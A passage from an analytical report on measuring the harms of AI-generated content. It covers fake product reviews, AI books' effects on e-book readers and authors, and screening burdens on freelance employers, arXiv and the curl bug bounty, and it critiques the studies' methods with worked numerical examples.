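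These samples differ too much to subtract one share from another. Still, if about 3% of reviews are generated and 12% or more are fake, people probably wrote most of the fake ones. An AI detector would miss those and would flag some honest reviews.

Spero found that 93% of the generated reviews carried the verified-purchase badge, and concluded that the badge is no longer a reliable sign. That conclusion requires knowing what share of human-written reviews have the badge. Honest buyers who use a chatbot would have it, and so would people recruited on Facebook, who have to buy the product to earn their refund. Spero also found that 74% of the generated reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones, which suggests that a larger share of the generated reviews were fake. But satisfied customers may also be more likely to let a chatbot write their reviews. Knight and colleagues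 found similar star ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews.

### Has AI increased review fraud?

The market for fake reviews was large before ChatGPT. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found sellers of a wide range of products buying them on Facebook. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023) reports about 23 Facebook groups active in a typical week, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 seller posts a day.

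Suppose that in 2021, 100 of every 1,000 reviews on a site were fake, all written by people. If 100 are fake now and AI wrote 60 of them, fraudsters have changed tools and buyers are no worse off. If 160 are fake and AI wrote 60, AI has probably added to the fraud. AI wrote 6% of all reviews in both cases, so an AI detector can't distinguish them. Investigators need to count fakes from before and after ChatGPT's release using a method that doesn't depend on the wording. Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus that the links between reviewers and products show who is buying reviews. Overgoor and colleagues' method uses such links, so applying it to each year's reviews since about 2018 would provide the count.

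A seller who buys a fake review on Amazon gives away the product and pays Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. Gandhi and Hollenbeck calculate that this comes to roughly the cost of making the product plus a quarter of its price. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, one fake review costs about $21. Each extra sale earns the seller about $6 after Amazon's 15% commission, so the review pays for itself after three or four sales. The reviewer usually gets nothing beyond the refund, so a chatbot that writes for free hardly lowers the cost. On a site where anyone can review a plumber without proof of purchase, writing is most of the cost. If AI has increased fraud, the increase should be much larger there than among verified Amazon purchases, and a difference-in-differences study could compare the two.

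Falling prices from review brokers would be further evidence, as would new fakes in languages that the sellers don't speak. In a footnote to its rule, quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC warned that AI lets bad actors produce realistic fakes "quickly and cheaply". That forecast is plausible, but the FTC had not measured the effect. Knight and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of reviews that individual reviewers wrote as they took up AI. However, their comparison leaves out accounts that fraudsters created after ChatGPT's release, where a flood of fakes would probably appear.

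### What removal figures show

Platforms publish large removal figures to show they are dealing with fake reviews. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, or 7.4% of all reviews submitted, and caught 90% of the fakes automatically. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fakes in 2023.

The number of fake reviews a platform removes can't show whether shoppers see more fakes or fewer. Suppose fraudsters submit 8 million fake reviews one year and the platform removes 4 million, then removes 6 million the next year. If fraudsters submitted 8 million again and the filter improved from catching half to catching three quarters, the number that got through fell from 4 million to 2 million. If the filter still caught only half, fraudsters submitted 12 million and 6 million got through. The number removed would also rise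 if the platform mistakenly deleted more honest reviews.

A rising total of removed reviews also can't be attributed to AI unless the platform reports how many of them were generated. According to Gandhi and colleagues, a platform gains most from persuading shoppers that it polices reviews strictly, so it has a motive to publish impressive totals however many fake reviews it misses.

The catch rate would be more informative. Researchers who have watched a seller recruit reviewers on Facebook know which products to look at, and can check months later how many of the resulting reviews are still on Amazon. A platform could test its own filter by investigating a random sample of the reviews it let through, using payment and account records that outsiders can't see, and publishing the share that turned out to be fake.

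## Measuring producers' losses: the book market

In the simulated Amazon markets, fake reviews cost honest sellers about four times as much as they cost buyers. Researchers can study producers' losses more closely in the book market, because Amazon sells most of the world's e-books and individual titles can be tracked from the day they appear. Two 2026 studies did this using Pangram's AI detector, and their findings seem to conflict. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that AI books have left readers better off and find no sign that these books have driven out earlier authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues find that the average self-published novel earns less than it used to, even if it contains no AI text.

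### Estimating how many people use a book

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon month by month in 30 categories. About 100,000 appeared each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 in late 2025. They drew a random sample of about 331,000 of the ten million titles released since 2020.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the researchers used the number of ratings each book had. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they scaled each count up to the number they would expect six years after release. They recorded the ratings in February and April 2026 and worked out how fast books of each age were gaining them. If a six-month-old book has 10 ratings, and such books typically quadruple their count by six years, it counts as 40. A book with no ratings counts as a small positive number, based on how often such books get their first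 ratings.

The method assumes that readers will keep discovering books from 2025 as they did older books. If readers forget generated books sooner, the method overstates how much people will use them.

The number of ratings a book has is a reasonable but imperfect guide to its sales. Reimers and Waldfogel compared ratings with sales estimates for e-books sold between 2017 and 2022 and found a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. The fitted relationship implies that a book with one rating has sold about 31 copies and a book with 100 ratings about 680, so ratings exaggerate the sales gap between popular and obscure books.

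### A lower average and more modest successes

Average use can fall while the number of books that are read rises. Suppose 1,000 travel guides come out each month and 100 of them get fifty readers each. If 2,000 generated guides are added each month, and 100 of those also get fifty readers each, the share of guides that do so drops from 10% to under 7%, but travellers can choose from 200 such guides instead of 100.

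Reimers and Waldfogel found that average use fell after 2022, and fell most in the categories where releases grew fastest. But the 500th most-used book in a category each month had more readers than the 500th did before. The top 200 ranks did not gain readers. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the 100th book sells a median of 686 copies in five years and the 1,000th a median of 57, so the gains were among books with small readerships.

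They also ran Pangram's detector on the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but flagged 30% of releases in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. A cruder calculation gives similar shares without a detector. If every release above the 2022 level were an AI book, AI books would make up about two thirds of releases at 300,000 a month.

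AI books attracted 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month. Most of that gap arises because new and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. The gap was only 35% to 40% as large between books that the same author published with and without AI. In an extreme case, one author's 456 titles in one sample had collected 37 ratings in total.

### How a gain of a half became 7%

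The researchers used a version of the logit model to estimate consumer surplus from use. Their estimate of how much readers gained has shrunk with each revision.

| Version | What it compares | Change in readers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books produced as in 2023–25 with books produced as in 2020–22 | +21% for actual releases, +53% if releases tripled |
| NBER summary, 1 May 2026 | The same | About +5% for actual releases, about +10% if releases tripled |
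| May 2026 revision | Each year's releases with and without the AI books | +0.4% for 2023, +3.3% for 2024, +7.2% for 2025 |
| Latest revision | AI books' contribution | "Only modestly" positive |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel compared a steady state in which every available book came from the recent process with one in which every book came from the older process. If the number of releases had stayed the same, lower average use would have cut readers' surplus by 13%. Doubling the number of releases would have raised surplus by 24% and tripling it by 53%, which their abstract rounds to a "quarter to a half". *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, repeats the 13% fall but gives much smaller gains and doesn't explain the change.

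The January simulation tripled the number of books by drawing more titles at random from everything released in 2023–25. According to later detection results, roughly half of those titles contained no AI text. The simulation therefore multiplied successful human-written books along with the generated ones, although nearly all the actual growth was in AI books. Releases did reach about three times the 2022 level in 2025, and the estimated gain that year is 7% under the revised method.

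The January comparison also relied heavily on the scaling of ratings. Any error in estimating how much a 2025 book's ratings will grow directly affects a comparison between 2025 and 2020, but it mostly cancels out when the researchers compare AI books with other books released in the same year, as they did in May.

The revised calculation from May could not have shown that AI books harmed readers, because taking books away always lowers readers' surplus in a logit model. The January calculation could, as the 13% fall shows. Removing the AI books also assumes that their authors would otherwise have written nothing, although some would have written a book without AI that readers liked better. The 7% gain applies only to the value of books released in 2025, and it would be smaller if measured against everything people can read, including older books.

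Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) also replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title of the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. "Usage" describes the data better, since they observed what people rated and bought. The history of the estimate suggests that a surplus figure for a flooded market means little unless it is reported with the comparison used to calculate it.

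### What the same model implies for authors

Reimers and Waldfogel's model implies how much use the AI books took from other books, though they didn't calculate it. They assume a market so large that new releases account for only a small part of it, so the result depends almost entirely on the share $a$ of all use that goes to AI books and on $\sigma$, which measures how much new books compete with each other instead of with everything else people could do. The share of AI-book readers who would otherwise have read another new book rises from almost none at $\sigma = 0$ to all of them at $\sigma = 1$.

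$$\text{readers' gain} = (1-a)^{-(1-\sigma)} - 1$$

$$\text{other books' loss of use} = 1-(1-a)^{\sigma}$$

The 7.2% gain implies that AI books received about 12% of the use of 2025 releases, although they made up more than half of the titles. The paper gives readers' gains for three values of $\sigma$, and the second formula gives the matching losses.

| $\sigma$ | Readers' gain | Loss of use for books without AI |
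|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 (main estimate) | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

Readers gain and other authors lose in every row. When books are closer substitutes, readers gain less and other authors lose more. The main value of $\sigma$ comes from the researchers' earlier work on books from before ChatGPT. If generated romances resemble existing romances more closely than those books resembled each other, the bottom row is more accurate.

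The share $a$ is probably too low because it is based on ratings as a stand-in for sales. AI books have few ratings, and books with few ratings sell more than their ratings suggest, so both the gain and the loss could be larger.

Reimers and Waldfogel nevertheless describe the use of human-written books as stable, but month-to-month variation in their graph could easily hide a 5% fall. On the graph's logarithmic scale, such a fall is about 0.05, while the gap between AI and other books is close to 1. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors who had published before ChatGPT released more books afterwards. This is evidence of how much those authors published, and an author can publish more while earning less from each book.

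### Daily sales of 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues could measure earnings more directly because one of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales, prices and rankings for about 500,000 e-books. They started with self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026 and dropped titles with almost no sales. They drew a random sample in proportion to each genre's share of releases and obtained the full text of every book. They classified a novel as having "substantial AI text" if the detector found signs of AI in more than a quarter of its passages.

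| | Share of titles | Share of launch revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% AI text | 20.0% | 11.3% | 10% |

If the researchers counted only novels with more than half AI text, those novels would make up 15% of titles and 7.1% of revenue. With either cutoff, the share of revenue is roughly half the share of titles. But the shares in the table are averages over three years, and novels with substantial AI text had reached about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026.

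Reimers and Waldfogel found higher shares than these, partly because they also counted nonfiction and books that never sold. Travel releases grew the most, ninefold between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, while romance releases roughly tripled.

The publisher that supplied the data competes with self-published novels and could benefit from evidence that generated books do harm. The researchers limited its influence by choosing titles without knowing how much AI text each contained, and they published their code. But the agreement for the sales data bars them from releasing it, so outsiders can't check the most important figures.

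### Growth that the sample builds in

The best-known result is that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by about 54%. Rogelberg's Fortune article *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) presents these multiples as evidence that more AI books came at the expense of revenue. Holloway's article for the Alliance of Independent Authors, *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books Really Sets*, misreports them as rises of almost 20% and less than 10%.

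Much of the gap between the two multiples would exist without AI, because the sample contains no novels from before 2023. Every novel in it was new in the first quarter, but by early 2026 it included three years of older novels, most of them past their peak sales.

Suppose that authors release 100 novels every quarter, and that each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels earn $340,000. The number of selling novels has grown 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, so revenue per novel has fallen by 74%, even though authors release novels at the same rate and each novel earns as much at a given age as before.

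Actual releases did increase over the period, so the 19.2 figure combines real growth with the effect of starting from zero books, and a quarterly total can't separate the two.

### Novels with no AI text

Chakrabarty and colleagues use a better test that compares novels at the same age. For each novel that sold at least one copy, they added up revenue from advance orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale, then compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025. This avoids the empty-shelf problem. Revenue per novel fell in six of eight genres.

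To rule out a change in the mix of novels as the explanation, they repeated the comparison using only novels with no AI text. Revenue per novel fell in every genre except fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%.

The average for human-written novels could still have fallen because more beginners published their first novels in 2025 than in 2023, even if established novelists sold as much as before. Following the same authors from one year to the next would have settled this, but the researchers didn't do so.

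The no-AI group also changes when authors start using AI. A successful novelist who lets a chatbot write a few passages leaves the group, which lowers its average. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors are more likely to use AI, and their departure would raise the average. On balance, these changes may hide part of a loss rather than make a loss appear where there is none.

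Misclassified AI novels would have the opposite effect. If the no-AI group included more low-earning generated novels each year, its average earnings would fall even if human authors lost nothing. This is unlikely to matter much here, because a generated novel counts as human-written only if every passage goes undetected.

Dropping the novels that hardly sold may also hide some of the loss. A novel stayed in the sample if it reached a sales rank of 1.5 million or better at any time before July 2026. A novel from January 2023 had more than three years to do that, while one from December 2025 had about six months. The older group can therefore include novels that earned very little at launch but sold better later, which makes launch revenue in 2023 look lower and the fall since then look smaller.

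The biggest gap in the evidence is the period before 2023. Revenue per novel may already have been falling, since self-publishing was growing long before ChatGPT. Launch revenue rose in 2024 in every group, including novels with substantial AI text, then fell in 2025. Something other than the volume of AI books must have affected sales in at least one of those years.

### Genres and the subscription pool

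If AI books caused the fall, human-written novels should have lost the most revenue in the genres with the most AI books. The fantasy, supernatural and horror genre fits this pattern. It had the least AI text and was the last to get it, and it was the only genre where revenue rose. For this reason, Chakrabarty and colleagues consider a market-wide decline an unlikely explanation. But this is only one genre, and if revenue had risen in a single genre for some unrelated reason, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it was also the genre with the least AI text.

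They also looked at the top 25 novels in each genre and month. Where AI novels were rarest, novels with no AI text held about 88% of the places, and where AI novels were most common, about 63%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because an AI novel can enter the top 25 only by pushing another novel out. Human-written novels could sell as many copies as before and still hold fewer places.

The top 25 also covers only novels in the sample, which was very small at the beginning. The growth figures imply about 380 novels at the end of the first quarter. About a dozen of those would have been science fiction, so all of them would have made the top 25.

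Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay Amazon about $12 a month to read as many of the included books as they like, and Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund according to pages read. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected more damage in genres that rely on the service, because AI novels compete there for the same borrowing. In those genres, the lead in sales share of no-AI novels over novels with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller than in other genres.

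A smaller lead doesn't show that human authors earned less. Subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost, so AI novels might do better in genres that rely on subscriptions, such as romance, simply because readers take more chances. The comparison also covers only a handful of genres, and those that rely on subscriptions may differ from the rest in other ways.

Whether the pool is really shared depends on how Amazon sets the fund. If the fund were fixed, every page read in a generated novel would dilute the payment for every other page. For example, if people read 10% more pages in total, and all the extra pages were in AI novels, each page would earn 9% less, even for authors who had lost no readers.

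Amazon hasn't kept the fund fixed, though. It paid out $45 million in July 2022, at a US rate of $0.0043 a page, according to *Another big rise for Kindle Unlimited KDP Select Fund in July 2022* (2022). Written Word Media's *kdp global fund payouts* lists $58.1 million for June 2025 at the same rate. Amazon reports that authors earned $70.3 million in total from the programme in May 2026. In an older article, Written Word Media infers from the same pattern that Amazon enlarges the fund as people read more, to keep the rate steady.

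At these rates, the fund paid for about 10.5 billion pages in July 2022 and 13.5 billion in June 2025, a rise of 29%. These figures are rough because rates differ between countries. Generated novels therefore haven't reduced the dollar payment per page, although inflation has reduced its value. They can still reduce a novelist's income if subscribers read them instead of the novelist's books.

Kindle Unlimited may also distort the revenue figures, which the researchers calculated by multiplying copies sold by price. Their data don't separate purchases from borrowing. If the data count a borrowed novel as a sale, some of the measured revenue was never paid.

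### Earnings per book and earnings per author

Both studies mainly measure books, but the harm to producers depends on how their earnings change. If revenue per book falls by 10%, a novelist who goes from two books a year to three earns 35% more, while one who still writes two earns 10% less.

In the latest revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel report that established authors have released more books while their output without AI has held steady. If those steady releases each earn less, as Chakrabarty and colleagues find for novels with no AI text, writers who avoid AI are probably losing income. Readers can still gain a little, because they have more books to choose from. The evidence that authors as a whole earn less is weaker, because some who use AI may have made up the loss by publishing more.

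The evidence on output is less clear than it first appears, because the 287 authors who increased their output came from a group of 385 who had all released further AI books. That group excluded anyone who tried AI once and stopped. Of all 824 authors the researchers followed after their first AI book, 311 published more per month than before. For some of those 311, the sample contained no earlier books, so any later release counted as an increase.

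Pen names add to the uncertainty. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each name on a cover as an author, but they mention one producer who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 names in a year. Counting those names as 21 authors understates how concentrated the output is. It also splits one person's income 21 ways, which could make novelists' average income look lower than it is.

### Telling dilution from ordinary competition

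A human author can lose sales to generated thrillers because readers enjoy them more, which is ordinary competition, or because there are so many that readers never find the human author's book, even though they would have preferred it. Sales figures look the same in both cases. In Rogelberg's article, Chakrabarty suggests that a little-known author's book may no longer appear among related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. Amazon could check this with its records of which books it showed to whom. If shoppers saw human-written novels as often as before but bought fewer, ordinary competition would be the better explanation.

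Outsiders could learn a lot from the sales of older books, because the text of a novel published in 2021 doesn't change, so changes in the quality of human writing can't explain a fall in its sales. Researchers could compare its sales in its third and fourth years with those of novels from 2016 at the same age, and check whether any shortfall is larger in genres with many AI books. Both studies used sources that may allow this, and the sales estimates that Reimers and Waldfogel used for their check go back to 2017. The comparison would also show whether revenue per book was already falling before ChatGPT.

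Amazon also has information that researchers have had to guess. It pays royalties to accounts, so it can probably link many of the pen names that belong to one person. It also requires authors to declare AI-generated text, but doesn't show these declarations to customers. Authors may not tell the truth, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosure to readers in any of the novels they studied. Even so, Amazon could compare the declarations with a detector's results and with each author's total income.

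A change in Amazon's rules may provide something close to an experiment. Amazon has limited uploads since 2023, but reports of the current limit differ. Rogelberg reports a limit of three titles a day, while Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, reports ten a week. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports in *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) that Amazon cut the limit in 2026 to two new titles per format a week.

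Such a cap would stop a producer who uploads ten books a week from a single account but would hardly affect a novelist who writes two a year. If volume is what hurts human authors, their revenue should recover most in genres where a few accounts had been releasing dozens of titles. If it doesn't recover even though fewer new titles appear, the lost sales probably went to the minority of AI novels that readers wanted.

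## Measuring the burden on people who screen submissions

An editor, an employer or a software maintainer usually has to look at a submission before rejecting it, whereas readers never see most generated novels. A careful letter or a polished paper used to take time to write, so people with little to offer were less likely to bother, and careful writing was a fair sign that the rest was good too. The economist Michael Spence described such signals in 1973. They work only if sending one is harder, or less worthwhile, for weak candidates than for strong ones. AI models have removed most of the effort for everybody, so screeners get more submissions, learn less from the writing and have to check more of the substance.

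### Two quantities to measure

The simplest measure of the burden is screening time per accepted item:

$$\frac{\text{submissions}\times\text{minutes per submission}}{\text{accepted items}}$$

Suppose a magazine's editors receive 100 submissions a month, spend ten minutes on each and accept 10. They spend 100 minutes screening for each piece they accept. If chatbots raise the number of submissions to 400 and the editors accept 12, that figure rises to 333 minutes. Their total screening time rises from about 17 hours a month to 67, and they accept two more pieces.

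Time per accepted piece is a misleading measure if the editors refuse to work longer. With 17 hours for 400 submissions, they can spend only two and a half minutes on each, and the time per accepted piece falls to 83 minutes. That looks like an improvement, but they are probably accepting worse pieces and rejecting better ones. To check this, the magazine could have a second editor carefully read a random sample of submissions and compare the decisions.

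An investigator can also measure how well a visible feature, such as a tailored cover letter, predicts quality before and after AI tools arrive. This requires scores for the feature that are comparable across the two periods, and a separate record of how good each submission turned out to be.

### Cover letters for freelance jobs

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short letter and a price. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the particular job. Letters copied almost word for word from another application received no credit for tailoring.

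Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, a one-standard-deviation advantage was worth a price cut of $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each extra point fell further, by nearly two thirds.

Letters written before ChatGPT were informative, even though workers spent only about a minute and a half, on average, reading the job post and writing. Workers who spent longer generally wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters from the AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023 scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. In 2024 the time a worker spent, which employers can't see, still predicted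 a five-star job almost as well as before, but the letter's score no longer did.

Galdin and Silbert's data also give a rough measure of the screening burden. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the share of jobs that ended in a hire fell by about 3%, so employers received 2.2 times as many applications per hire. They estimate from clicks and rankings that employers seriously considered only about 12 applications per job before and 17 after. If each took as long to read as before, screening time per hire rose by nearly half. Employers saved time by ignoring most of the extra applications, but this meant more workers applied without anyone reading their letters.

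To estimate who gets hired when letters carry no information, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data, then removed the letters from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group lost about 4% of their surplus, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

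The simulation probably overstates how much hiring has changed so far, because real letters still had some value in 2024. But it keeps the number of applications fixed, so the employers' small gain leaves out the time they spend on extra applications. Employers could not simply rely on reputation instead, because what they could see of a worker apart from the letter and the price, including ratings on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

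### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether an AI model had helped to write it, and counted authors as AI users from their first flagged paper onwards. Compared with similar authors with no flagged papers, AI users later posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, which covers social science.

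These are associations, and they could make AI look more effective than it is, because an author in a productive spell posts more papers and so has more chances to be flagged. The increases were largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest, from 24% to 46%, for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers may therefore be sound work by people who used to be held back by the difficulty of writing in English, and an editor who treated all the extra papers as junk would lose that work.

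Kusumegi and colleagues then tested whether complex writing, with long sentences and long words, still predicted merit, using publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for merit. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Some reviewers may have recognised and disliked AI prose, so part of the reversal could reflect their taste rather than the quality of the science.

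An editor who can't tell which papers were written with AI may learn nothing about a paper's quality from the complexity of its writing. Suppose 40% of plainly written papers deserve publication, compared with 50% of complexly written papers by people working without AI and 30% of those by AI users. If half of the complex papers come from each group, 40% of them deserve publication, the same share as for the plain ones.

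According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If submissions had kept growing at the 2016 to 2024 rate, the last figure would have been about 24,700, nearly 16,000 lower. AI may not have caused all of the difference. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, which at ten minutes each would take 1,500 hours, a month's work for about nine full-time staff.

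Some honest authors no longer get a review. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that turned a paper away unread because it had more submissions than it could review. Measuring screening time per accepted paper would miss this loss, because the journal spent hardly any time on the paper.

### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data that billions of devices and applications contain. From 2019 its maintainers ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the bounty had uncovered 81 real flaws and paid out more than $90,000. By then about a fifth of new reports were AI junk. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explains that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and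 usually involved several members of a team of seven.

ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. The curl project ended the bounty on 1 February. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also by Stenberg, junk submissions were no longer a problem by April, but the number of reports had doubled.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
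|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published |
| 5 November 2026, one batch from Anthropic | 45 at once | 11% |
| One week in late November 2026 | 8 | None |

Suppose each report takes three hours of the team's time, which is a low guess. At a 5% confirmation rate, the team spends 60 hours for each real vulnerability, and at 15% it spends 20. Measured by screening time per accepted item, the problem had shrunk by two thirds. But ten reports a day take 30 hours of work a day, and the team also has to develop the program.

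### When the submissions are valid

Correct reports take longer to deal with than ridiculous ones, according to Stenberg's (2026) slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, which add that the reports are easy to generate and rarely contain fixes. Once the team confirms a flaw, it also has to fix it, document it and carry the fix into older versions that it still supports. The 5 December 2026 issue of the newsletter *Daniel's week* reported that curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and was adapting 43 patches for three older versions. Another 25 findings had just arrived from Anthropic, and the team postponed all of them until after its next release.

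Overload depends on how fast submissions arrive as well as on their quality. A project that can assess eight reports a day and receives ten falls 60 reports behind in a month, even if every report is correct. An investigator should therefore track the size and age of the backlog along with the time per accepted item.

The batch of 45 came from an Anthropic service that scans important open-source software for security problems. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. At three hours a report, the batch took 27 hours per confirmed vulnerability but only 3.3 hours per genuine problem of any kind, so the result depends heavily on what counts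 as accepted. The team had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which makes the 11% confirmed in this batch hard to compare with the 15% in spring.

Most of these bugs had never caused a user problems, and Stenberg calls the findings trivial. Ignoring all AI reports would still be dangerous, because Anthropic had earlier found a high-severity flaw in curl (*Daniel's week*, 14 November 2026). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that refusing to fix a real vulnerability because an AI found it would betray curl's users. He adds that some maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases.

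In an informal poll for *High-Quality Chaos*, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects said they had seen the same trend. Outside software, Newsroom America carries a notice that the computer scientist Donald Knuth has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books, because readers with AI can send them faster than he can check them. The harm these backlogs do is harder to measure. For security flaws, the relevant figure would be how many attackers exploit a flaw while its report is waiting, and nobody has published that for curl.

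### Removing rewards and charging fees

Junk reports to curl stopped soon after it ended its bounty, which fits the idea that people had been sending them in the hope of money. But this is a poor natural experiment because AI models also improved over those months, and the other projects' experience suggests that better tools explain much of the change. Honest researchers, whom the bounty had paid about $1,100 per flaw on average, now work unpaid.

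A submission fee would act on the same incentive. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns $1,000. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's output with a 1% chance of success would earn $10 on average, so a $20 fee stops them. A skilled researcher with a 30% chance would earn $300 on average and still pay the fee. If better models raise the first person's chance to 15%, their average reward rises to $150 and the fee stops hardly anyone. Fees are therefore better at deterring junk than at limiting valid reports, and they deter people for whom $20 is a lot of money. Neither curl nor arXiv charges a fee, so we can't tell from their records how many honest submitters one would deter.

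### Submission limits

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it works out better rules. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), who quotes the policy, rejected submissions count towards the limit but papers that a co-author submits don't. An honest author with two rejections in the first week has to wait until the next month to submit again. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

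The first results are not impressive. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. But October is a day longer, so daily submissions rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed growth slightly, or October may have been an ordinary month. A similar server without a limit would be a useful comparison if authors weren't moving to it from arXiv.

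The limit may also miss most of the growth. If AI helps an author go from two papers a year to three, that author is still far below the 24 a year that arXiv allows. arXiv could check this from its own records by counting how many of the extra papers came from people who used to submit more than two a month.

curl limits something slightly different. According to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, a contributor may have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not AI helped. This is gentler on good contributors than a monthly quota, because they can submit again as soon as the maintainers have dealt with a change. It works less well when the maintainers are the ones who are late.

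### AI-assisted screening

Software could do the first sort. Suppose the magazine with 400 submissions, 12 of them good, uses a filter that removes 80% of the weak ones and 5% of the good ones. The editors read about 89 pieces, and the screening time per accepted piece falls from 333 minutes to 78, which is less than before submissions surged. If submitters learn to fool the filter and it catches only 40% of the weak pieces, the screening time per accepted piece rises to about 214 minutes.

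*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) suggests that this is a real possibility. The filter also harms honest submitters by removing 5% of good submissions, and the editors won't see this unless they read a random sample of the rejects. curl uses AI bots to review code changes, but people still check and approve every change, so the bots may improve the code without saving much time.

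### Declarations and identity checks

Rules that depend on honesty have worked poorly. LWN, a news site about free software, recounts that curl began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers that journals sent out for review within two months, all of which Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. The journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete, and the editors declined to act. Munger made these judgments by reading the papers, without using a detector, so some could be wrong.

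Verifying identities would make bans harder to evade, but it would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who reports a flaw in an employer's software. An identity check also doesn't show whether a report is any good. Screeners would be tempted to judge a report by the name on it instead of reading it, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may come to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. This would disadvantage unknown authors, including the non-native English speakers whose output rose most with AI.

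curl has instead tried to spread the work. Since late October, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Each report takes as much work as before, and attackers get slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. In *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 Stenberg credits the policy with giving newcomers more places to start, in a year when curl has accepted code from a record 200 or more people. AI tools have helped many of them as well, and Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their contributions.

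## Attributing the loss to models and their makers

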